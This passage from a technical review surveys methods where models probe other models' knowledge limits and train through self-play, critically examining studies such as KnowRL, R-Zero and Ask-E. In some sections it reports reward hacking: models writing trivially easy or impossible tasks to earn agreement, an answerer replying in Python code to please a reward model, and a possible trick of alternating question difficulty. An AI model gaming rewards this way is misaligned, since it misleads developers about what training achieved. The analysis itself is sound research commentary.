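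Exact checks of this kind work for code, calculation and word games, but not for most of what people ask about history, law or medicine. For those subjects, the nearest substitute is a document that the challenger can read and the answerer can't. The challenger writes a question from a passage and takes the correct answer from the same passage. That answer is only as reliable as the passage and the challenger's reading of it, and the game can test only what somebody has written down.

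## Experiments that search for the limits of a model's knowledge

A developer can run the questioning half of such a game without training the answerer. In these studies, a challenger probes the model to collect questions that it can or can't handle. The studies differ mainly in how the challenger recognises a limit. It may look for contradictions, uncertain replies, failed tasks, or questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

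### Contradictions under cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tests a model's claims by cross-examination. The answerer makes a claim, such as that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The challenger asks questions about the claim, reads the replies, and can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". In this example, the answerer named Hymenaeus when asked directly who the god of marriage was, so the challenger rejected the claim. Neither model looks anything up, so the method relies on false claims conflicting with the model's other answers more often than true ones do.

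One model can play both roles with different prompts. Cohen and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, using closed-book questions and checking the verdicts against the datasets' answers. When they asked ChatGPT directly whether it was sure, it expressed doubt about 17.9 percent of its wrong answers on TriviaQA. When it cross-examined itself, it rejected 80.8 percent of them by majority verdict over three cross-examinations. Of the claims it rejected this way, 84.5 percent were wrong, compared with 79.9 percent for the direct question. ChatGPT's answers therefore contained evidence of its errors that the direct question mostly missed, which is encouraging for any scheme in which a model tests itself.

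Repeating the examination may matter more than the dialogue within it. Cohen and colleagues report results as F1, which combines the share of wrong claims the challenger caught with the share of its rejections that were right. With GPT-3 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the majority verdict of three examinations had an F1 of 78.0, which fell to 68.3 without follow-up questions. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. Each examination took six or seven questions on average, so three took about 20 questions.

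The method fails when a model's false beliefs support one another. One answerer claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, it repeated the number and described each vertex as a point where three edges meet, which is true of a cube. The researchers read a sample of 96 examinations. In about 80 percent of the cases where the challenger accepted a false claim, the answerer had given false supporting answers.

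### Uncertainty as a guide

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, search for the boundary by following the model's uncertainty. They measure it with entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many:

E = −Σ P(w) log P(w), summed over the words w in the vocabulary

Whether a question lies inside the model's knowledge boundary is a hidden state, which the challenger can only estimate from the replies. The search goes as follows:

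1. The challenger picks a question, usually the one it expects to earn the most reward and sometimes a random one.
2. The target model replies, and the challenger records the entropy E of the reply.
3. The challenger updates its belief. The probability that the question lies inside the boundary is σ(β(T − E)), where T is a threshold, β sets how sharply the probability changes around it, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
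4. The challenger earns a reward equal to the change in entropy since the previous reply, |E_previous − E|, and learns from it which questions pay.
5. The episode ends if the entropy is below the threshold or the challenger has used up its questions. Otherwise, it asks another.

With T at 40 and β at 0.1 (a value chosen here for illustration), a reply with an entropy of 26 gives an 80 percent probability that the question is inside the boundary, and a reply with an entropy of 60 gives a 12 percent probability.

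The targets were ChatGLM2-6B, ChatGLM3-6B and LLaMA 7B-Chat, small models several generations old. Wang and Lu used a stronger model, GLM-4-9B, to write the questions because they assumed that it knew more than the targets. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can find its own limits, and a developer using the method on a leading model might have no stronger model to write the questions.

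Across more than 2,000 replies, the entropies formed two clusters, one at 40 or below and one at 170 or above, with only about 20 percent in between. Wang and Lu read this as a narrow boundary between what the models know and what they don't. But the sample questions from the two clusters differ in kind:

| Classed as inside the boundary | Entropy | Classed as outside the boundary | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
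| What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War? | 26.63 | What challenges might future telemedicine face? | 205.71 |
| Which Enlightenment thinker was against the separation of powers? | 27.84 | Are there limits to human creativity? | 211.29 |

The questions on the right are open-ended, and a model may have all the facts it needs to discuss them well. Their scores are probably higher partly because the replies are longer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the entropy at one position in a reply can't exceed about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,000), so values near 200 are presumably sums over whole replies. If so, a long essay scores higher than a one-line answer even when the model is equally sure of each word, and the two clusters may mostly separate essay questions from factual ones.

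The paper's main comparison used three sets of questions that people had already labelled as answerable or unanswerable: KUQ, SelfAware and the Infeasible Benchmark. The balanced score averages the success rates on the two kinds of question, so a method that treats every question as answerable scores at most 50.

| Question set | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Balanced score | Best rival method |
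|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 61.4 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 61.5 |
| SelfAware | 76.7 | 56.5 | 66.6 | 63.0 |
| Infeasible Benchmark | 80.1 | 60.3 | 70.2 | 63.1 |

Entropy outperformed every other method, including asking the model how sure it was, on all three question sets. Because people wrote these questions, the result supports entropy as a signal but does not show whether the search works.

Two other experiments involve the search. In one, the target models' expressions of uncertainty matched the labels on the generated questions about as well as those on KUQ. For LLaMA 7B-Chat, the F1 score was 0.725 on the generated questions and 0.732 on KUQ. But the labels on the generated questions came from the entropy thresholds, so the scores on those questions measure agreement between two signs of uncertainty. The other experiment compared the challenger with human experts and with random questions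 from a popular science book. The challenger and the experts both brought entropy down to 40 or below, and the experts did so faster. The random questions never reached that level in 50 rounds. This experiment measures how quickly a questioner finds something the model is sure about, and asking a trivial question would achieve that at once.

### What the entropy reward pays for

Wang and Lu's formula rewards a change in entropy in either direction, although they describe the reward as a reduction in entropy. A challenger that steadily lowers entropy from 205 to 26 receives 179 in total, however many steps it takes, while one that alternates between hard and easy questions can receive nearly that much on every turn.

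The stopping rule limits this trick because a reply with entropy below 40 ends the episode, but the challenger can avoid that by choosing easy questions that score just above 40. If it alternates between entropies of 205 and 45 for ten questions, it earns 9 × 160 = 1,440, leaving aside any reward for the first question. In practice, the total reward settled at 110 to 120 per episode, less than the 160 from a single swing, so the trained challenger doesn't seem to have learned this strategy.

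Even without the trick, the reward is poorly suited to locating a boundary. It is highest when the model finds one question in a pair trivial and the other hopeless. Someone trying to locate the boundary precisely would ask pairs of questions that fall closer and closer together on either side of it, which would shrink the reward.

The search can find questions on which a model is unsure, but it counts a confidently wrong answer as known because nothing in the loop checks whether answers are correct. If the target model gives the wrong year for a minor treaty with an entropy of 20, the belief formula puts the question well inside the boundary. The question about the Russo-Persian War has no single answer, because Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties, yet the model's reply had an entropy of only 26.63.

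### A model that examines itself

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a challenger that both writes tasks and marks the results, and that may be the same model as the answerer. The challenger starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, it reads a sample of the archive and writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a scoring rule. It then sees how the answerer does and may revise the tasks up to five times. GPT-4o compares the new family with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is new and interesting. The archive records a task as a capability if the answerer consistently solves it and as a failure if the answerer consistently fails it.

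With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks in 25 subject groups. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each task kept. GPT-4o failed some simple tasks, such as starting with 5, adding 3, multiplying by 2 and subtracting 4, where it answered 10 instead of 12. Its success rate was 54.8 percent on advanced multi-step mathematics, 70.2 percent on puzzles, and 100 percent on both legal texts and recipes.

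There is some reason to doubt the perfect scores. A program marks tasks that have one correct answer, but GPT-4o judges the rest, including most writing tasks. People who reviewed the tasks considered 92.2 percent of them clear and valid, and their marks agreed well with the automatic ones overall (F1 of 0.86). But the automatic marks were slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks. When people marked the answers, the success rate fell steeply as the tasks' human-rated difficulty rose, but it hardly changed under automatic marking. A self-marked search is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where most of the model's limits are likely to be.

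People can miss errors too. GPT-4o described a solid object from its front, side and top views, and Lu and colleagues present its answer as a surprising success. The front and side views both show a block with a triangular top, but GPT-4o called the object a square pyramid. It also contradicted itself by saying the pyramid was 3 units high from base to apex but 5 units high in total.

The results also depend on which model writes the tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote them for GPT-4o, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including quantum-inspired biology and the design of alien languages. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several challengers. Even after 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles, about a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new, so the search had not covered everything the model could or couldn't do.

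Although GPT-4o examined itself, the experiment didn't test its self-knowledge. The instructions suggest that the challenger consider whether the model will succeed at a new task, but the method doesn't score that prediction. A developer could easily add such a test by recording the challenger's estimated probability of success before each attempt and comparing it with the result.

### Aiming a question between two models

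*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) has the challenger write a question that exactly one of two answerers gets right, so the question must be neither too easy nor too hard. Pratt and colleagues call such a question "calibrated", a word that here describes difficulty rather than stated confidence. This task is harder than making a model fail. With only one answerer, the challenger could get a right answer by asking any very easy question, or a wrong one by asking for something hopeless, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without knowing much about the answerer.

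In each session, the environment selects two answerers. The challenger asks both of them four trial math questions and receives their answers with short summaries of their reasoning. It then writes a final math question, which both answerers attempt and a separate reference model solves three times. The challenger succeeds if the three reference answers agree and exactly one answerer matches them.

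In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions for a Mistral model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion. Both correctly found the remainder of 2023^2023 divided by 100 and solved problems about a number sequence and dice. They differed on the number of eight-letter sequences of A, B and C that avoid the pair "AB". Mistral gave 1,393, and Qwen gave the correct answer, 2,584. Gemini's final question was a close variant that used six letters drawn from A, B, C and D, and again only Qwen got it right.

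Pratt and colleagues used 20 answerers, which make 190 pairs, and ran ten sessions per pair, or 1,900 sessions for each challenger.

| Challenger | Sessions in which exactly one answerer was right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

Weaker challengers failed mostly by writing questions that were too easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when the two answerers were far apart in size and worst when both were strong. Its successes don't look like luck, because the weaker answerer was the correct one in only 8.8 percent of them.

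The reference answer comes from a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and could be wrong. Pratt and colleagues respond that they are measuring how the models' answers divide, much as a teacher can see, without working out the solution, that part of a class has settled on one answer. When they marked the sessions again with Claude Opus 5, no challenger's score moved by more than 0.6 percentage points. That makes the ranking of challengers fairly secure, but the reference answers wouldn't make a reliable answer key, because strong models can share a mistake.

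Requiring three matching reference answers also makes a question about a coin toss less likely to succeed. If every model guessed heads or tails at random, the three reference answers would agree a quarter of the time, and exactly one answerer would match them in half of those cases, for a success rate of 12.5 percent. With a single reference answer, the rate would be 50 percent. Pratt and colleagues saw no such behaviour in practice.

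They also trained a challenger, Qwen3.5-4B, for 200 steps in three separate runs. It received 1 point for a question that exactly one answerer got right, 0.2 for one too easy and −0.2 for one too hard, with smaller adjustments for format and a bonus for variety. The 12 answerers were no stronger than the challenger and stayed fixed during training, unlike in designs where challenger and answerer train together. The challenger's current weights generated a single reference answer, so no information came from a stronger model.

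The trained model then made eight attempts at each problem in four sets of competition mathematics. The table gives the average over the three runs.

| Test | Problems | Average accuracy before | After | Solved at least once in eight before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.06% | 67.36% | 87.78% | 90.00% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.17% | 57.22% | 83.33% | 83.33% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.00% | 45.97% | 70.00% | 72.22% |
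| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.91% | 44.90% | 70.25% | 71.25% |

Most scores rose slightly. On the 30-problem tests, one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the largest test, both measures rose by about one point. Writing well-aimed questions may have improved the model's mathematics a little, but these tests don't measure whether it became better at identifying which of its answers were right.

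### Judging other models and knowing oneself

To find another model's limits, a model must estimate how hard a question is and which steps are likely to go wrong. It could apply the same judgement to itself, which is part of what self-knowledge requires. But the challenger in Ask-E can read the answerers' marked replies, while a model answering a user's closed-book question has none. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write questions without first seeing these replies, its success rate fell from 44.9 to 16.3 percent, and 81.7 percent of its questions were too easy. Much of its skill therefore lies in reading replies and working out where they went wrong.

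The challenger also drafts a solution to every question it writes, though it may not detect errors in those solutions. If a solution is correct, the question is within the challenger's own knowledge, so this kind of search is better at finding what weaker models don't know than what the challenger doesn't know.

Ask-E would also reward a general sense of which questions are difficult, which can be mistaken for self-knowledge. The existing design allows a sharper test because both Qwen challengers are also among the 20 answerers, so each appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. If a challenger had special access to its own limits, it should have an advantage on those 19 pairs, especially without trial questions.

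### Cost, coverage and the source of truth

| Study | Cost | Coverage | What decides that an answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 6 to 7 questions per claim, or about 20 with a majority of three | One claim at a time, on any subject | Consistency with the model's other answers |
| Wang and Lu | Up to 50 questions per episode in the comparison with experts, plus access to word probabilities | Chosen topics in the sciences and humanities | Nothing; low entropy counts as knowledge |
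| Lu and colleagues | About $450 for 5,000 rounds | Open-ended; 1,330 tasks in 25 groups | A program, or GPT-4o as judge |
| Pratt and colleagues | About 19,000 answers from the answerers for each challenger | Mathematics; 190 pairs of models | Three matching answers from another model |

Of these researchers, only Cohen and colleagues compared the challenger's verdicts on closed-book answers with an independent answer key. Their method is also the narrowest, since it examines claims that somebody has already chosen. The open-ended search covers far more subjects at low cost, but the model being tested does much of the grading. A developer could combine the two, using a broad search to propose subjects and then cross-examination to pick out doubtful answers for checking against documents.

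Coverage is hard to judge without a list of what a model knows. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) uses agents to extract distinct, valid facts from a model until new ones stop appearing. In its experiments, larger models yielded more facts, particularly on obscure subjects. The total depends on the procedure, though, so the model might still recall a fact the agents failed to extract if a user asked about it in different words.

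Newer searches put more emphasis on whether a failure will recur. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides a fixed budget between exploring new areas and examining known weaknesses, and it groups individual errors from verifiable tests into recurring types. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends this to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. After a failure, it creates sibling tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the subject, data or output format. Across 22 agent configurations and 10 benchmarks, it collected 1,244 explained failures and produced 536 descriptions of failure types. Sibling tasks partly address the selection problem, because errors that happened by chance should mostly not recur on new tasks.

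## Training on questions a model sets and marks itself

Searching for a model's limits doesn't improve its self-knowledge unless a developer trains the model on what the search finds, and that training requires a way to mark answers. Several training methods have the model mark its own answers, so they need no documents or human labels. Most of them reward agreement among several answers the model gives to the same question. This is inexpensive and doesn't require an expert in the subject, but answers that agree can all be wrong.

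### Agreement about what is feasible

*KnowRL*, by Sahil Kale and Devendra Singh Dhami, comes closest to a model learning its own limits by questioning itself. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The model reads three sample tasks and writes new ones that it considers feasible. Repeating this 10 to 15 times gives about 50 to 60 tasks.
2. The model judges each new task eight times as "feasible" or "infeasible". It reasons about the task but doesn't have to complete it.
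3. Each task earns a reward equal to the share of the eight judgments that match the majority.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model to make high rewards more likely.
5. The model goes through the same steps with tasks that it considers infeasible.

The task's reward is 0.75 if six of the eight judgments match, 1 if all eight match, and 0.5, the lowest possible reward, if they split evenly.

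The sample tasks come from a set that starts with 100 tasks the model wrote and grows in later rounds as new tasks with high agreement are added. People checked the starting set, although Kale and Dhami describe the training as free of external supervision. Graduate-level students confirmed the model's solutions to 50 feasible tasks, and people also reviewed its explanations of why the other 50 were infeasible.

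This is self-play because one model plays both roles, but it isn't adversarial. A task near the boundary of the model's knowledge, where the judgments split, gets a lower reward than one that is obviously easy or obviously impossible, so the reward steers the questions away from that boundary. In the confidence game described earlier, by contrast, the challenger gets the highest reward for finding a confident mistake.

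The reward also doesn't depend on whether the judgments are correct:

| What would happen if the model tried the task | Judgments | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| It would succeed | 8 feasible, 0 infeasible | 1.000 |
| It would fail | 8 feasible, 0 infeasible | 1.000 |
| It would fail | 3 feasible, 5 infeasible | 0.625 |
| It would fail | 4 feasible, 4 infeasible | 0.500 |

A unanimous mistake earns the full reward, while a correct but hesitant judgment earns 0.625. In support of the method, Kale and Dhami argue that models already have some capacity to judge their limits, which training can strengthen. If the majority judgment is usually right, training the model towards it will correct stray judgments, but it will also reinforce mistakes wherever the majority is wrong.

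Kale and Dhami list a temperature of 0 for the eight judgments, which means the model always picks its most probable next word. Eight judgments of the same task would then be nearly identical, and almost every task would earn close to the full reward. If the training really used this setting, the reward barely distinguished between tasks, and it's unclear what produced the improvements.

### Gaming the reward

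During training, Kale and Dhami noticed that the models were writing overly simple or overly complex tasks, because certain keywords and phrases reliably produced agreement. This is reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They added three filters:

- A redundancy filter removes tasks whose wording is too close to that of existing ones.
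- A keyword filter removes tasks that mention things like images, video or training models, since a text-only model easily recognises that it can't do them.
- A fluency filter removes tasks that the original model finds very improbable as text.

None of the filters checks whether a judgment is right. The tasks that Kale and Dhami print from round 25 are still far from the limits of what the models can do. Llama 3.1 8B's feasible task was to translate "The cat sat on the mat" into French, and its infeasible task was to identify the exact cause of the Permian–Triassic extinction with irrefutable evidence, which nobody can do. Qwen 2.5 7B's infeasible task was to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customer emails. A model may well refuse that request, but the refusal reflects its rules of conduct rather than a gap in its knowledge.

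### What improved

Kale and Dhami tested both models every five rounds. In the first test, each model wrote 500 new tasks, half meant to be feasible and half infeasible, and then judged them. The second test used 1,000 questions from SelfAware, half of them unanswerable.

| Round | Llama 3.1 8B, own tasks (accuracy, %) | Qwen 2.5 7B, own tasks (accuracy, %) | Llama 3.1 8B, SelfAware (F1, %) | Qwen 2.5 7B, SelfAware (F1, %) |
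|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.56 | 39.22 | 56.12 | 62.17 |
| 5 | 36.78 | 43.19 | 58.01 | 64.88 |
| 10 | 39.32 | 45.78 | 58.65 | 65.94 |
| 15 | 41.11 | 46.71 | 61.76 | 67.22 |
| 20 | 42.13 | 46.77 | 62.34 | 67.89 |
| 25 | 43.12 | 48.01 | 63.11 | 68.23 |
| 30 | 42.99 | 48.29 | 63.10 | 68.29 |

The paper reports gains of up to 28 percent in accuracy and 12 percent in F1, but these are relative. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.56 to 43.12 percent, or 9.56 percentage points, and its F1 score rose by 6.99 points. With 500 tasks, chance alone can move accuracy by about four points either way. The overall gains are larger than that, but most of the changes from one table row to the next are not.

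Progress levelled off between rounds 25 and 30, and Kale and Dhami didn't have the computing power to continue. They compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, so the results don't show whether the method works better than training on labels from an answer key or training the model on its own text for the same number of steps.

The SelfAware scores are the stronger evidence, because the training didn't produce those questions. But SelfAware tests whether a model can recognise questions that nobody can answer, which is a different skill from recognising gaps in its own knowledge. The F1 score may also overstate the ability of a model that declines too often. If F1 here measures how well the model detects unanswerable questions, a model that called all 1,000 questions unanswerable would correctly label half of them and miss no unanswerable ones, for an F1 of 66.7. Llama never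 reached that score, and Qwen was below it at round 10 and first passed it when tested at round 15.

### The test behind the accuracy figures

In the first test, *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write tasks they could do and tasks they couldn't. After removing malformed tasks, they gave each model 800 of its own to attempt, half of each kind. The model could either answer or declare the task infeasible and choose one of 11 reasons, such as missing context or insufficient expertise.

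Accuracy in this test is the share of tasks on which the model's two verdicts agree. For an infeasible task, the model must also give the same reason both times. This may be why KnowRL's untrained models could score below 50 percent, the score expected from random yes-or-no answers. The five larger models scored 70 to 80 percent on their tasks. GPT-4o reached 80 percent with a longer prompt and Mistral Large with a plain one.

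The disagreements varied with the type of task. On tasks meant to test the limits of their abilities, models usually erred by writing a task as feasible and later declaring it infeasible. On tasks with missing or muddled context, most models made the opposite error, answering tasks they had written to be unanswerable.

Low agreement is good evidence of poor self-knowledge, since a model that gives two different verdicts on one task must be wrong in one of them. High agreement is weaker evidence of good self-knowledge, because the test doesn't check whether the answers are right. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a "feasible" task that asked for a story of exactly 200 words, with an adjective in every third position, a two-syllable word in every fourth, a compound word in every seventh, and no word used twice. If a model attempts this task but breaks half the rules, the test still counts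 the task as feasible both times.

KnowRL's use of tasks the model writes itself weakens the first half of its results. Training rewards the model for writing tasks on which its judgments agree, and the test measures whether the trained model's judgments agree on new tasks it writes. The score could rise because the model has learned to write more clear-cut tasks, with no change in how well it judges a given task. A fixed set of tasks, written before training and checked by attempting them, would distinguish this from better judgment.

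### Consistency without correctness

Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko (2024), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a related loop and measured correctness as well as consistency. They asked each model to propose topics and then write a question it believed it couldn't answer. The model answered each question once in the usual way and ten more times with random variation. A separate program compared the answers and scored them from 0 (fully consistent) to 1 (not consistent at all). A score of at least 0.5 counted as a gap in the model's knowledge.

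In another experiment, a program picked topics at random, with no instruction to find a gap. The table shows the share of 3,000 questions that the score flagged as gaps. It omits two models that couldn't write concise questions.

| Model | Asked for a question it can't answer | Given random topics |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Intel's version | 4% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 29% | 31% |
| RWKV-5 Eagle 7B | 41% | 45% |
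| Phi-3-small | 9% | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini | 8% | 36% |

Every model found fewer gaps in its knowledge when asked to look for them. This may be partly because models tend to return to familiar topics when they choose their own. The scoring could also hide some successes, because it counts a question as known if the model's answers are consistent. If a model correctly chose a question beyond its knowledge and replied "I don't know" all eleven times, the question would be counted as known. Even so, these small models don't seem able to find their gaps on request.

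Ferdinan and colleagues then trained two of the models on the questions that the score had flagged. GPT-4o supplied the correct answers and people checked them, so this stage did have an outside answer key. A model that answers inconsistently may still know the answer. For 283 of the 922 questions flagged for Mistral 7B Instruct, the model's original answer was close to the correct one, so these turned out not to be gaps.

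After training, Ferdinan and colleagues asked the models the same questions again. Mistral's average inconsistency score fell from 0.73 to 0.30, and its correctness, as graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.19 to 0.30. Phi-3-mini's inconsistency fell from 0.73 to 0.38, but its correctness stayed at 0.39. Ferdinan and colleagues interpret the fall in inconsistency as a reduction in what the models don't know. A developer who measured only consistency would likewise have concluded that Phi-3-mini's knowledge had grown, even though its answers were no more accurate.

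### Questions at the edge of the answerer's ability

Most research on challengers and answerers aims to make models better at mathematics or programming, with self-knowledge at most a by-product. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model and no questions or answers. They train the copies in turns:

1. The challenger writes a mathematics problem, and the answerer solves it ten times.
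2. The most frequent of the ten answers becomes the majority-vote label, which the method treats as correct.
3. The challenger earns a reward that depends on the share of answers matching the label, and learns from it for a few steps while the answerer stays fixed.
4. The updated challenger writes 8,000 problems. The method keeps those where three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
5. The answerer trains on these problems, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

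If p is the share of answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch.

| Answers matching the label | Challenger's reward before the penalty | Used to train the answerer? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | no |
| 9 of 10 | 0.2 | no |
| 7 of 10 | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 of 10 | 0.6 | yes |
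| 1 of 10 (all different) | 0.2 | no |

The reward peaks at one half because that is where the answerer has most to learn. Huang and colleagues justify this with a mathematical result showing that the gap between the current answerer and an ideal one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. This expression is also the unavoidable part of the Brier score, as described earlier. A game for teaching mathematics therefore gives the challenger the highest reward for questions that a game for finding miscalibration should not reward.

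A question about the result of a coin toss shows how far the two aims diverge. If the answerer guesses heads or tails at random, the challenger earns 0.75 on average, and the question passes the filter 89 percent of the time. Training then rewards the answerer for naming whichever side happened to win the vote. R-Zero's challenger writes competition mathematics, where such questions are unlikely, but a problem with two plausible readings could have the same effect.

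The filter also discards every problem on which eight or more answers agree, as too easy to teach anything. But the answerer will get some of these problems wrong in the same way almost every time. R-Zero gives its challenger little or no reward for finding these confident errors.

### How a wrong majority becomes the label

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. The answerer gives 18 five times, 12 three times, and two other numbers once each. The most common answer, 18, becomes the label, the challenger earns the full reward, and the problem passes the filter. Training then rewards the five answers of 18 and gives nothing to the three correct ones. If the answerer later gives 18 nine times out of ten, the problem drops out of the training set as too easy, and the answers show almost no sign of the earlier doubt.

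Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, give an example from a similar game, though they use it to show that the problems were getting harder. After 20 training steps, the challenger wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The answerer calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69 but kept only the 3, so it gave 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the sampled answers dropped the fraction, 235 became the label.

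Training on majority votes can still raise accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives its more common answer 60 percent of the time. If that answer is right on 70 percent of the questions, a single reply is right 54 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Training the model to always give its more common answer raises its accuracy to 70 percent, because it no longer gives wrong answers to the questions where its more common answer was right.

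The model's calibration gets worse if one measures confidence by how often it repeats an answer. Before training, it repeated its favoured answer 60 percent of the time and was right 54 percent of the time, a fair match. After training, it repeats its answer 100 percent of the time and is right 70 percent of the time. Its Brier score worsens from about 0.25 to 0.30, even though accuracy improves by 16 points. When the model is wrong, it now gives the same wrong answer every time, so comparing its answers with one another would no longer reveal the error.

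This is an extreme case, and a real model might keep a trace of doubt in its stated confidence or its internal states. Phi-3-mini's results suggest the basic effect is real, although its training used outside answers. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that reinforcement learning had degraded a small model's calibration, which is also consistent with this effect.

### What happens over repeated rounds

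R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9 in the main comparison, and its average over three tests of general reasoning from 26.3 to 31.2. With an untrained challenger, the mathematics average reached only 45.0, so training the challenger to find hard problems helped.

The labels got worse as the problems got harder. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 problems after each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, the majority-vote labels were correct for 79, 69 and 63 percent of the problems. A fixed answerer from the first round scored 59, 53 and 47 percent on the same three sets, which confirms that the problems had become harder for it. Huang told VentureBeat that the decline in label accuracy is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves.

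They also tried using one shared model for both roles instead of two copies. Each round of answerer training lasts 15 steps.

| Training steps | Two copies: mathematics score | Two copies: labels correct | One shared model: mathematics score | One shared model: labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 30 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
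| 60 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

These label figures are lower than GPT-4o's partly because the problems were different and, at least for the two-copy version, a different model, Gemini, did the marking. The trend is the same. With two copies, the mathematics score peaked in the third round and then dropped sharply. With one shared model, it peaked in the first round, and by round three only about a third of the labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of overconfidence, in which a model that sets and solves its own problems carries the same bias into both jobs. These results count against the simplest form of self-testing, in which a single set of weights does everything.

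Bad labels don't fully explain the collapse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 70.6 percent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8 percent of its labels were correct. Larger models began to decline later, but all of them eventually got worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its biases, whatever the quality of the labels.

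### Rewards that measure something else

In Chen and colleagues' game, one model acts as both challenger and answerer, and it answers each question four times. The challenger earns 1 if some but not all of the answers match the majority, and 0 if all four are the same or all four are different. Chen and colleagues considered having the challenger supply the correct answer, but saw no reason to trust its answer over the answerer's when both have the same weights. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters.

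| Test | Before | After self-play | Reward for answer format only | Challenger never updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 93.4% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| Programming | 32.0% | 39.1% | not applicable | 34.3% |

Rewarding the answerer only for formatting its answer correctly produced 11.3 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, but only 3.5 of the 15.7 gained on multiplication, so the model did learn something from the majority vote on multiplication. Scores on the two mathematics tests were nearly as high when the challenger was left untrained. All the trained scores are also somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues report the best test result from each run's 100 training steps.

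For programming, the challenger writes five tests with each problem, and the answerer's reward is the share of tests its program passes. Running a program is a more objective check than a vote, but the model also writes the tests. The challenger gets a reward of 1 when the answerer's program passes some tests and fails others. If one of the five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four, and the challenger gets the full reward because of its own mistake.

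*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* uses a separate reward model, trained on preferences between responses, to score each response instead of relying on majority votes. The Meta team found that this could also fail, because with one reward model the answerer began replying to most queries in Python code, whether or not that helped. They added a second score, in which the original model rates each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and whether the user will probably like the response. Both players receive this score, so the challenger no longer gains just by making the answerer fail.

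The resulting model won 40.6 percent of comparisons against the untrained one on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Because ties are possible, the untrained model would win about a third of comparisons against itself. Training on an existing set of instructions gave a win rate of 40.9 percent, and adding self-play afterwards raised it to 43.1 percent.

None of the seven criteria covers whether the response is true. After 1,000 steps of training, the challenger generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. The answerer's response described this as "highly challenging, if not impossible" but still included a design. It also stated, without any caveat, that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times.

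### Possible repairs

Keeping the challenger and the answerer as separate copies delays the collapse, as R-Zero's results show, but both copies start from the same base model and share its false beliefs. Using several different models as answerers would expose more errors, since a mistake peculiar to one model would cause disagreement. Ask-E uses such disagreements to pick its questions. Comparing the models' answers wouldn't expose a misconception that they had all learned from similar text.

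*J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge, developed alongside the challenger and the answerer, again without starting data. A judge could catch errors that a vote misses if checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is often true of a long proof or a program, where a faulty step may stand out. But checking a closed-book fact, such as the year of a treaty, means recalling the same fact, so a judge built from the same model adds little.

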